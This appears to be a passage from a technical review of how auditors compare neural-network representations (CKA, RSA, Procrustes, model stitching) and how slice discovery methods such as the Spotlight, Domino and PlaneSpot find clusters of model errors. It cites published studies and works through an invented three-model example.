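Here Q is the number of neurons sampled from each representation, and γ is the effective number of directions over which its variance is spread. If γ is 300 and Q is 200 for both, two perfectly matching representations score about 0.40. The remedy also leaves out the pairing of each neuron with itself. The effect of sampling neurons matters mostly for brain recordings, but it would also affect an auditor who kept only a random subset of a layer's neurons to save storage.

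*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no correction can remove the bias completely, because CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning no formula whose average over repeated samples always equals the true value. The paper also studies a related measure that does have one, the distance between the two centred similarity tables, where CKA measures the angle between them. The estimator's error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are, so it can work for natural images even with limited data.

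These methods don't help with Model C. The debiased CKA is about −0.32 for A and B but still 0.99 for A and C. The squared differences between the similarity tables sum to 2,048 for A and B but only 16 for A and C. The methods correct for having too few inputs or neurons, whereas the problem with Model C is that shape accounts for little of the variance in Model A.

### Calibration and the claim that models converge

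In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on the same representation of the world as they get larger, even if some learn from images and others from text. If this were true, an auditor would gain less from checking one large model's representations against another's. Much of the evidence came from similarity scores that rose with model size.

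Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that two features of larger models raise such scores automatically. One is width. The expected CKA between unrelated representations is of order d/n, in line with the calculation above. A measure based on neighbours is much less affected. It finds each input's k nearest neighbours in both spaces and calculates the share that the two sets have in common, which by chance averages k/(n − 1). With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1% at any width.

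The other feature is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers, each a chance for a high score, and deeper models have more.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a method that works for any similarity measure:

1. Calculate the score s for the correctly paired inputs.
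2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, recalculate the score, and repeat, for example 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and find the threshold τ that marks roughly the top 5%.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Calibration would change a raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 to 0.25 and leave a perfect score at 1. If the researcher plans to report the highest score over all pairs of layers, they have to apply the same new order to every layer in each shuffle and then record the highest score for that shuffle. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflated the result.

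They then repeated the original comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, linear CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Other measures of the overall arrangement of inputs also lost their trend. When they measured shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85 after calibration.

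The models agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how close those neighbours are. A version of CKA that gives most weight to short distances showed no similarity after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore suggest the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. Video models gave a similar result, but only the two larger video encoders showed a clear rise in shared neighbours.

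These results weaken the evidence for global convergence but don't disprove it. Gröger and colleagues say they can report only whether calibrated evidence is present, because similarity has no natural scale. Their method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so related inputs, such as frames from one video, need more restricted shuffling. Xiong and colleagues add that a zero point found by resampling doesn't correct for a biased selection of inputs or neurons. The findings give an auditor comparing two models more reason to use lists of neighbours than exact distances, although two models can agree about neighbours and make the same mistakes.

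Calibration can't detect what Model C has lost either. With only four inputs, a third of all shuffles reproduce the score of 0.99 exactly, so the calibrated score would be zero. With hundreds of inputs of each of the four kinds, shuffled scores would be close to zero, so the calibrated score would stay at about 0.99.

### How much the choice of inputs matters

Every similarity score is computed on a particular set of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) examines how well scores carry over from one set to another. It uses linear CKA to compare every pair among 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then correlates the scores for every pair of datasets. The correlation averages 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Model pairs that are more alike than others on one dataset therefore tend to be more alike on another, but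 a correlation of 0.756 leaves over 40% of the variation in the scores unexplained.

The scores carry over between datasets less well than their order. They were fairly stable for pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity, and varied most for pairs in the middle. Results on aircraft photographs and two sets of medical images agreed poorly with those on most other datasets, so an auditor who found two models similar on everyday photographs would have little basis for assuming they were similar on medical images.

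The training objective made the largest difference. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, had the most consistent relationships across datasets. The least consistent comparisons were between models trained to classify labelled images and models trained to match images with text. The paper suggests that these two types adapt to the categories they saw in training and so behave less predictably on other material, but it also notes that the models' objectives and training data are strongly correlated. For example, none of the image-text models had trained on ImageNet.

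In the invented example, the choice of inputs can reverse the result. If the auditor uses only circles, shape doesn't vary and all three models match perfectly, with a CKA of 1. If the auditor uses only red things, A and B still score 1, but Model C gives every input the same representation. Its centred table is then all zeros, and the CKA formula divides zero by zero. Holding colour constant exposes the missing feature that the full pool hid, but the auditor would have to suspect a problem with shape to choose such a pool.

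## Does a similar geometry mean similar behaviour?

Models A and B have a CKA of only 0.22, yet both can sort the four coloured shapes by shape without a mistake. Model C can't do this at all, even though its CKA with A is 0.99. These numbers are invented, so they show only that such cases are possible. How much such cases matter for real networks depends on how tightly a network's task constrains its internal distances.

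### One function, many geometries

The simplest network with a hidden layer has two layers and no nonlinear steps. The first layer multiplies the input x by a table of weights, W₁, to give the representation h = W₁x. The second multiplies the representation by another table, W₂, to give the output:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Suppose we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix and Q⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes it. The new output is W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, which equals the old output for every input because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. But the representation changes from h to Qh, and the similarity between inputs i and j changes from hᵢᵀhⱼ to hᵢᵀQᵀQhⱼ. All such similarities stay the same only if Q is a rotation or reflection.

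Models A and B differ by this kind of change. Here Q divides colour by 3 and multiplies shape by 3, which moves the red circle from (3, 1) to (1, 3). If A's output is its shape number, B's readout can produce the same outputs by dividing B's shape number by 3.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights that solves a given task as well as a two-layer linear network can. These weights can vary even more than Q allows, because the first layer can also pass on differences that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the second layer cancels them. They illustrated this with a network that places items in a hierarchy, choosing weights that solved the task while the items' representations formed the shape of an elephant. The resulting similarity table had a clear structure unrelated to the hierarchy.

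The function can also change while the representation stays the same, because only the readout has to change. For example, Model A could use the same four points to sort by colour or by shape. When Braun and colleagues moved simulated networks randomly among the less constrained solutions, the RSA correlations between the networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not they computed the same function.

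Robustness can remove this freedom. Suppose small random errors disturb the weights. With suitably scaled errors, the average loss then grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

which is the total squared size of the representations plus that of the readout weights. An error in a readout weight does more damage when it multiplies a large activation, and large readout weights magnify errors from the first layer. The solutions that minimise this sum all have the same similarity table, which depends only on the training data. A network of this kind that sorted by shape would drop colour altogether, because colour enlarges the representations without helping the output. Its distances would then reflect the feature it uses.

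Noise in the inputs has no such effect, because the error it causes depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the function the network computes. Good performance on new data doesn't determine the representation either.

Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits. They altered its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until the activations together formed a picture of two elephants, while the network's predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same. They also made changes that preserved the network's function exactly, such as duplicating neurons and halving the outgoing weights of each copy. When noise was added to the weights, the networks with rescaled, duplicated or useless extra neurons got worse faster than the originals.

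Ordinary training would not produce an elephant. The digit network started from small weights, and its similarities followed the digit classes before anyone altered it. Braun and colleagues leave open how training arrives at a solution, though they note that common training methods may favour solutions with small weights. An auditor therefore can't assume that geometry will match function in every network, even if training often produces such a match.

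### Two arguments for a link

If two representations contain exactly the same information about the input, they must contain the same information about any label that the input determines. This is the core of the argument in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026). The converse is false, because two models can agree on a task and discard different details that don't matter for it.

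A readout can use only the information it can extract. Almudévar and Ortega therefore choose a family of mappings, such as all linear ones, and measure how much of one representation's variance the best mapping in that family can reconstruct from the other. They do this in both directions and take the lower result as the score.

The score depends heavily on which family of mappings is allowed. If all linear mappings are allowed, Models A and B reconstruct each other perfectly and score 1, while A and C score 0.9 because C can't reconstruct the tenth of A's variance that comes from shape. If only rotation, reflection and uniform scaling are allowed, the score for A and B drops to 0.36, while the score for A and C stays at 0.9. CKA and RSA resemble this stricter score, which accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% in RSA in comparisons between simple fully connected networks.

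Equal performance is guaranteed only if the score is perfect and combining two permitted mappings gives another permitted mapping. With a score of 0.9, Model C still sorts by shape no better than chance. If colour had size 30 instead of 3 in both models, the score would rise to 0.999, and Model C would still do no better than chance.

Results from real networks were more encouraging. Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image models, testing how well one layer could replace another. As the reconstruction score approached 1, the chance of keeping more than 95% of the original accuracy approached 100%. Many pairs with low scores also kept more than 95%. All the models were trained on labelled images, and none was a Transformer.

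Those tests used the labels the models were trained to predict, or broader groupings of them. Two representations that are equally useful for a detailed set of labels are equally useful for any broader grouping of those labels, but the reverse doesn't follow. In tests with 100 detailed classes and 20 broad ones, representations often agreed better on the broad classes. So two models could be interchangeable for recognising dogs and still differ on a rare breed.

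Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue in the opposite direction, from behaviour to representation, starting from the premise that a harder task has fewer possible solutions. They prove a result for networks built from a common kind of neuron, the ReLU. If two networks' representations are linear mappings of each other both before and after the ReLUs are applied, the individual neurons must match, apart from a change of scale. This is because a ReLU outputs zero when its total input is negative and the total itself when it is positive, which puts a kink in its response. A reversible linear mapping can't remove a kink, so the kinks in the two networks have to fall in the same places. Yamins and Nayebi then prove that agreement at the final layer spreads backwards through the network, which they call zippering.

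The results depend on demanding conditions. The task must be hard, meaning that it requires the kinks of many neurons in a layer, and zippering also requires networks without redundant neurons. The theorem doesn't cover some exceptional combinations of weights. Weights drawn at random would have zero probability of forming one, but trained weights aren't drawn at random. Yamins and Nayebi leave the question of whether real networks meet these conditions to future work.

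Zippering has another limitation in an audit because it starts from two networks whose final layers already agree, exactly or nearly, up to a linear mapping. It doesn't cover two models with the same accuracy that make mistakes on different inputs.

Even if two models have matching neurons, their distances can differ. Suppose Model A had 81 copies of its shape neuron, each with 1/81 of the original readout weight. Its outputs would stay the same, but its similarity structure would become that of Model B, multiplied by 9. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that RSA and CKA scores can be arbitrarily low between networks that compute the same function, and they propose removing such redundancy before comparing networks.

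Yamins and Nayebi also predict that, among networks that perform well, linear regression from one representation to the other will track behaviour better than RSA or CKA. Bo and colleagues earlier found the opposite, which Yamins and Nayebi attribute to the many poorly performing networks with random filters in that comparison.

### Testing the scores against changes in behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) had already tested the link between geometry and behaviour in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They wanted a similarity measure that detects the changes that affect what a network can do, and no others. In one test, they removed directions one by one from the last-layer activations of BERT, an early language model, starting with those along which the activations varied least. At each stage, they trained a simple classifier on what remained to separate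 positive from negative sentences.

The threshold was the distance between copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. A smaller change would look like ordinary variation between copies. The table shows the point at which each measure crossed the threshold. Classifier accuracy started at 80%, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Directions removed | Classifier accuracy by then |
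|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA thus did not distinguish the damaged layer from a normal one until the classifier had lost 17 points. The CCA method was the most sensitive to the damage but failed a different test, because it measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two copies than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy.

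Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, then adds up the squared distances that remain. It does better than CKA because it compares the sizes of the directions, while CKA multiplies their squares, which lets the largest directions dominate. When both representations are scaled to the same total size, squared Procrustes distance runs from 0 to 2. It is 0.10 for Models A and C, or 5% of the range, while CKA is only 0.6% short of a perfect match. But the Procrustes distance between A and B is 0.80, so Procrustes, like CKA, ranks C as much closer to A than B is.

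That test measured the accuracy of a new classifier rather than of BERT's own outputs. Ding and colleagues also examined 100 copies of BERT whose final training used different random seeds. The copies performed alike on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentences designed to defeat a shortcut based on shared words. Using only ordinary sentences, the researchers measured the distance between each copy's representations and those of the most accurate copy. They then compared that distance with the gap between the two copies' accuracy on the difficult sentences. The rank correlation was 0.57 for the CCA method, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA, so distances on ordinary sentences carried some information about failures on difficult ones.

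That result did not extend to their other tests. For models that differed in both their initial and final training, the correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24 on sentences with antonyms and between 0.03 and 0.12 on sentences with numbers. They were about 0.05 for image networks tested on corrupted pictures. This may be because the models' accuracies varied less in these tests. A survey by Klabunde and colleagues found little other work on the relation between geometric and behavioural similarity, and no measure that consistently performed best.

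RSA can give distorted results even when researchers know which features a network computes. Lampinen and colleagues compared many small networks, each trained on two known features. Pairs trained on the same two features should have been the most similar, followed by pairs that shared one, but the unequal variance of easy and hard features distorted that pattern.

### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

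Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, approached the problem from the other side. They asked what happens to CKA if some of the inputs move a long way in one direction while the rest stay put. If the next layer gives that direction no weight, the move can't affect the output. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the altered representation approaches

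ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / √(λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here ρ is the proportion of inputs in the smaller of the moved and unmoved groups, m is that group's average representation after centring, and the λs are the original variances along the main directions.

Suppose Model A had a third neuron that had no effect on its readout and responded strongly to the red circle and the blue square but not to the other two inputs. The original activations for those two inputs, (3, 1) and (−3, −1), average to zero, so CKA with the original model would approach zero even though every output would stay the same. A single outlier can have a similar effect, since the first factor is only about 0.0001 when one input in 10,000 is moved.

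Davari and colleagues confirmed this with the last hidden layer of a network trained on small photographs. They moved the layer's representations of some images without moving any across a class boundary. CKA between the original and altered representations fell to nearly zero, but the same classifier could still label both with over 90% accuracy.

They then trained a network to keep its outputs while changing the grid of CKA scores between its layers to match targets that included pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The grids came to resemble the pictures closely, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. They trained another network to have high CKA similarity between all its layers, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Training had moved the representations of part of one class far away from everything else, much as in the theorem, although the training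 objective didn't specify this.

Davari and colleagues point out that many applications of CKA may never involve such changes. But they advise particular caution with models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as ready-made models that people download. Auditors often examine such models, and a developer who knew that the audit relied on CKA could train a model to get a reassuring score.

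### Similar distances from different features

Two models can also have similar distances because the features they rely on occur together in the test inputs. If every circle in the test set were red and every square blue, a model that encoded only colour would have the same similarity structure as one that encoded only shape, up to scale. But given a blue circle, the first model would group it with the squares and the second with the circles.

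Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) built a case like this with real networks in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten classes. They trained another on the same photographs, each with a single coloured pixel added in a position that gave away its class. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between the classes in the first network.

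The second network labelled photographs perfectly when they had the pixel and did little better than chance when they didn't. On photographs with the pixel, its RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the positions of the pixels did not match the first network's distances. It was also low on photographs without the pixel.

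They repeated the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, using a small patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the brain data as well as a network trained on natural images did.

In both experiments, the shortcut was deliberately arranged to fit a known set of distances. Real datasets seem unlikely to contain such a coincidence, so Dujmović and colleagues also placed the pixels according to ordinary categories, with those for animate things close together and, within that group, those for faces close together. This arrangement was enough for a network to match human brain data as well as a normally trained one did. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three, so many different features could produce roughly the same distances. The experiments don't show that this explains any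 published RSA result, which would require finding the feature responsible.

Supporters of RSA can answer that the method has a narrower purpose. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, which builds on RSA, justifies the distance table as a summary of the information available to any linear readout, once the data are adjusted so that noise is equal in all directions. How the information is spread over neurons doesn't matter for this purpose. Some philosophers go further and hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations. On that view, to represent things alike is to have matching distances.

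The first answer is correct for an exact match. If two tables of Euclidean distances are identical, a rotation, reflection or shift turns one set of points into the other, so every linear readout of one has an equivalent for the other. A high correlation between the tables doesn't guarantee this, as Model C shows. The philosophical answer doesn't remove the auditor's problem, because the pixel network no longer matched the ordinary one when the pixel was absent. Dujmović and colleagues consider RSA useful for testing a specific hypothesis, such as whether brightness explains a set of distances. They object to using it to compare two complex systems and infer that they work in the same way.

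### Model stitching as a functional test

Model stitching is a more direct test. A researcher connects the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a small added layer, and trains only that layer. If the combined model is about as accurate as the second model, the first model's representation contains the information that the second model's later layers need.

Stitching gives the right answer for the invented models, where the task is to sort by shape:

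| Comparison | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | Result of linear stitching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.22 | 0.80 | 100% correct in both directions |
| A and C | 0.99 | 0.10 | 50% correct when C feeds A's readout |

The direction matters because a connecting layer can discard information but can't restore what is missing. Feeding A into C's readout would work, so a researcher who tried only that direction would miss the fault in C. Almudévar and Ortega found this asymmetry was common among their image models and recommend reporting the worse of the two results.

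The connecting layer is also the test's main weakness. A layer that is too simple may miss a mapping that exists, and one that is too powerful may do part of the task itself. Poor training of the layer can also lower the result. Two models with equal accuracy may still fail on different inputs, so an auditor would have to compare their individual errors.

Stitching can also give misleading results when features occur together. On photographs with the added pixel, the pixel network's representation identifies the class perfectly, so a connecting layer could probably translate it for an ordinary network's readout. The stitched model would then score well even though the two networks rely on different features.

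*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also compares which input differences the models are insensitive to. It pairs each ordinary test image with an artificial input that the model supplying the early layers represents in the same way. If the other model is insensitive to the same differences, it should treat each artificial input like the original image. CKA calculated on these artificial inputs could differ considerably from the stitching result. The method partly addresses the problem of shared shortcuts, but it depends on generating suitable inputs and still tests only one task.

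### What an auditor can infer from a score

Suppose an auditor compares a trusted model with a new version and gets a CKA of 0.99 after correcting for chance. This is good evidence that the two versions arrange the tested inputs similarly along the directions in which their representations vary most. The auditor should still test the new version, because a feature with 1% of the variance could have vanished, or the readout could have changed while the layer stayed the same.

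A low score is a reason to investigate. The auditor can recalculate it without the most extreme inputs, in case a few outliers are responsible, and then check whether a linear mapping can reconstruct each representation from the other. If it can, the two representations contain the same information, stretched differently. If it can't, one of them lacks information that the other has, at least in a form that a linear readout could use. The missing information may still be a detail that neither model's readout depends on.

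An auditor who has both models and the inputs can also compare the outputs directly. This shows whether the models behave alike on those inputs, and where they differ, labels show which of them is wrong. A similarity score could help most with inputs that nobody has collected, by giving a warning based only on familiar data. In tests by Ding and colleagues, the scores gave a moderately useful warning about one kind of unfamiliar sentence and almost none about corrupted pictures or sentences with numbers.

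## Searching for clusters of errors

An auditor with labelled inputs can list a model's errors without looking inside the model, but the list doesn't show what the errors have in common. Several hundred wrong answers may come from one problem or from fifty. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London, and it also got the direction from Ulaanbaatar to Paris wrong. The model may tend to associate cold places with the north, but two errors are not enough to tell.

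Slice discovery methods look for such patterns automatically. They take labelled inputs, the model's outputs and an embedding (another word for a representation), and return groups of inputs. The embedding may come from a different model than the one under audit. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires a group's average loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are, to exceed the overall average by some margin. The group must also be as coherent as possible, so that a person can interpret it. The inputs should not come from the training data, because deep networks often fit that data almost perfectly.

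The labels come from outside the model, so this kind of search does not rely entirely on it. The embedding still affects which errors are grouped together.

### An early search for confident errors

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the auditor starts with no labels and must pay for each one. The goal is to find errors that a model makes with high confidence, which an auditor who checked only its least certain answers would miss. For example, a classifier trained on images in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown may learn to rely on colour alone and then confidently label a white dog as a cat.

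Their method first sorts the model's confident answers into groups with similar features and similar confidence, then asks a person to label one input from each group. From then on, it samples from the group with the highest score, which is the error rate found there so far plus a bonus for groups with few samples. This makes the search return to groups that have yielded errors while still trying others.

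Lakkaraju and colleagues state two assumptions that also apply to later methods. The errors must clump together, and the available features must be able to distinguish the failing inputs from the rest, even if the model ignored those features. If either assumption fails, no search can do better than picking inputs at random. Nose shape and whiskers could distinguish the white dogs, for example. Lakkaraju and colleagues took their features from the data and treated the model as a black box. If an auditor instead used the activations of a classifier that relied only on colour, those activations might contain no information about nose shape.

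### How the Spotlight and Domino form slices

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search the audited model's last hidden layer, just before the output, for a ball-shaped region with a high average loss. Each input gets a weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where xᵢ is its representation, μ is the centre of the region and τ sets its size. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/√τ. The method adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ, as large as possible, while keeping the total weight Σkᵢ above a chosen minimum. Without the minimum, the region could shrink to the single worst error. To find another region, the method lowers each input's loss in proportion to its weight in the first region and searches again.

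d'Eon and colleagues chose the minimum by eye. Regions with 0.1% of the data were usually too small to show a pattern, and regions with 10% included too many inputs that the model handled well. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data.

One model they audited was trained on English sentences to classify text as positive or negative. Among Amazon reviews, the first region contained Spanish reviews, which the model consistently classified as negative. Checking the reviews with the highest individual losses would not have revealed this, because nearly all of them had star ratings that contradicted the text. For a model that predicted perceived gender from faces, the regions included side views, young children, shadowed faces and Black faces in poor light, although the method had no labels for age or race. Results for chest X-rays were less clear, and the researchers lacked the medical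 knowledge to judge whether some of the groups were meaningful.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use an outside embedding. For photographs it comes from CLIP, a model trained to place pictures close to text that describes them. After encoding the inputs, Domino assumes that each belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that each group has its own typical location in the embedding, mix of true labels and mix of predictions. It looks for the groups that make the data most probable, which means maximising

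Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) P(zᵢ | j) P(yᵢ | j)^γ P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here P(j) is the share of inputs in group j, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, label and prediction for input i. If γ is zero, the groups depend only on the embeddings. A larger γ favours groups with one kind of error, such as pictures of empty sky that the model labels "bird".

Domino then describes each group in words. It averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class to isolate how the group differs from ordinary members of that class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches this difference.

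The labels and predictions in Domino's formula can make up for information missing from an embedding. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for a red circle and "no" for the other three coloured shapes in the invented example, and Model C says "yes" to everything red. Its errors are the red squares, but its representation space places them at the same point as the red circles, so the Spotlight could return only a mixture of both. Domino's formula could still separate them by their labels.

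In general, if two inputs share both a last-layer representation and a label, the model gets both right or both wrong. So within a class, the last layer always separates errors from correct answers, though the gap may be small. It doesn't necessarily separate different kinds of errors.

### Tests with planted failures

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures, so researchers plant some and count how many a method recovers. d'Eon and colleagues took images from 60 narrow categories, such as dog breeds, and randomised the labels of all 50 images in one category. The Spotlight recovered most of that category with few images from others, scoring around 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they changed the labels without retraining the network, so the test shows only that the method can pick out a category whose images the network already places together.

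Eyuboglu and colleagues built a larger benchmark with 1,235 settings based on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, a subclass was rare in the training data. In others, the label was correlated with something irrelevant, or a subclass had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. It missed nearly two thirds of them, although every slice corresponded to a known category or attribute that people could easily have named. For photographs, Domino's top-ranked description of the slice was correct in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of failure.

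In these settings, a trained model may also have failures that nobody planted, so a method can lose points for finding a real problem. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues avoided this in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) with a test called SpotCheck. It generates pictures of simple shapes and trains a network to report whether a picture contains a square. They made 100 configurations, each with six to eight varying features, such as an object's colour or texture. Each network had one to three planted slices, which the paper calls blindspots, each defined by five to seven features. They mislabelled the training pictures in these slices. The networks were then about 99% accurate on other pictures and almost always wrong on those in the planted slices.

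Each method could return up to ten groups. A group counted towards a slice if at least 80% of its pictures belonged to that slice, and a slice counted as found if such groups together covered at least 80% of it. Plumb and colleagues also planted failures in networks trained on everyday photographs from the COCO collection, for example on zebras or on elephants with people, and lowered both thresholds to 50% for these tests. They compared the Spotlight and Domino with Barlow, which sorts images with a decision tree, and with their own method, PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot reduces the last layer to two dimensions and clusters the result together with the model's confidence.

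| Method | Source of the embedding | Slices found, synthetic pictures | Slices found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Audited model | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | Audited model | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | Another image model | 43% | 9% |

All four methods found a smaller share of a network's slices when there were more of them, which matters because earlier tests had mostly planted one slice at a time. On the synthetic pictures, all except the Spotlight did worse on slices defined by more features, which also contain fewer pictures. All four had trouble with slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture.

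Many slices were missed because they were merged with others. Between a third and just over half of the pictures in missed slices were in groups that combined several planted slices. Plumb and colleagues examined ten cases in which PlaneSpot had merged slices. In eight of them, the slices were clearly separate on its two-dimensional map, so the clustering had joined failures that the representation kept apart.

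### The model's own embedding or an outside one

Both teams also changed the embedding while keeping Domino's clustering the same, with opposite results. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested trained classifiers on photographs and measured how many of a group's top ten images belonged to the planted slice. CLIP and BiT, an image model trained without text, did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own last layer by nearly 15 percentage points. In SpotCheck, however, Domino found 80% of the slices with the classifier's own last layer and 64% with CLIP.

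Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP handles photographs better than synthetic shapes because its training pictures were probably more like photographs. This can't be the whole explanation, because PlaneSpot, which uses a layer of the audited model, still found more slices than Domino on photographs. However, the two methods also cluster differently.

The way the researchers planted the failures probably matters as well. A SpotCheck network learned to give the wrong answer for a particular combination of features. It had to detect the combination to do this, so its last layer should set those pictures apart. A network that fails because it has seen too few examples of a subclass need not set that subclass apart. The results of Eyuboglu and colleagues fit this explanation, because the classifier's own layer came much closer to matching CLIP when the failure involved a misleading correlation.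 They point out that a model that relies on a correlated feature will probably represent it.

An auditor can therefore expect the model's own representation to help most with failures caused by something the model has learned, such as a shortcut, and less with failures caused by distinctions it has not learned to make. SpotCheck provides little evidence about the second kind, because when Plumb and colleagues left the chosen pictures out of training instead of mislabelling them, the intended failures did not appear in any of 50 configurations.

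A search that uses an outside embedding can also miss failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings trained on images and text from the web may reflect social biases, which could make failures on some under-represented groups less likely to be found.

### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is a set of examples, and somebody has to work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs, without planting any failures. Fifteen computer science students then looked at groups of 20 photographs of the same type of object, such as trains or broccoli. Each group came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of errors. For each group, the students described a kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly.

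To check a description, the researchers collected up to 40 photographs that matched it, including ones the model got right. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of those were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The researchers used CLIP to find matching photographs, which may have favoured Domino, since it also uses CLIP.

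The students also marked which of the 20 photographs fitted their description, and this number had almost no relation to whether the description was correct. When at least 15 photographs fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions. Three students saw each group, but all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions.

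Plumb and colleagues explain how a coherent group of errors can mislead. Suppose a model recognises the zebra in 90% of 200 photographs that also show people. A method that looks for high error may return only the 20 photographs it got wrong, and a person who saw them would naturally conclude that the model can't recognise zebras when people are present. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods select for errors and so tend to return an unrepresentative sample of a larger group. The model's own last layer may make the problem worse, since it separates the errors in a class from the correct answers.

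The remedy is to test the description on examples chosen without regard to the model's errors. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, use a language model to collect them. If an auditor suspects that a filter for toxic comments makes more mistakes on comments about Muslims, the language model marks every related comment in a dataset. It can include comments that a keyword search for "Muslim" or "Islam" would miss, such as some that mention Saudi Arabia or Turkey. The auditor can then calculate the error rate for the whole group.

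### Errors that are wrong for the same reason

Even a correct description may not identify a separate fault. *HiBug2* (2025) defines slices by combinations of tags, such as a white object in a sitting pose. In a small experiment, fixing one slice also improved the model on slices that shared a tag with it, which suggests that the slices had a weakness in common.

In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) require the errors in a slice to have the same cause, which they look for in the training data. An influence function estimates how much removing a given training example and retraining the model would change the loss on a test example. Two errors count as similar if the same training examples influence them in the same way.

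A full list of influences would contain one number for each training example. The method, InfEmbed, compresses each list to about 100 numbers that approximately preserve the influences. It then applies K-means, a standard procedure that divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters.

Wang and colleagues work out what makes two examples similar in a simplified version that considers only the model's last set of weights. The similarity is

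(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × (x·x′)

where x is an example's last-layer representation, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p lists the predicted probabilities. Suppose a model calls two different cats dogs with 90% confidence. For each, y − p is (0.9, −0.9), so the first factor is 1.62. If the second picture is instead a dog that the model calls a cat with 90% confidence, the factor is −1.62. For a cat that it recognises with 99% confidence, the factor is only 0.018. Two errors thus end up together if they go in the same direction and have similar representations.

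This version can't distinguish two errors with the same last-layer representation, label and output, even if their causes differ. The full method can also use weights in earlier layers, where the two inputs may still differ.

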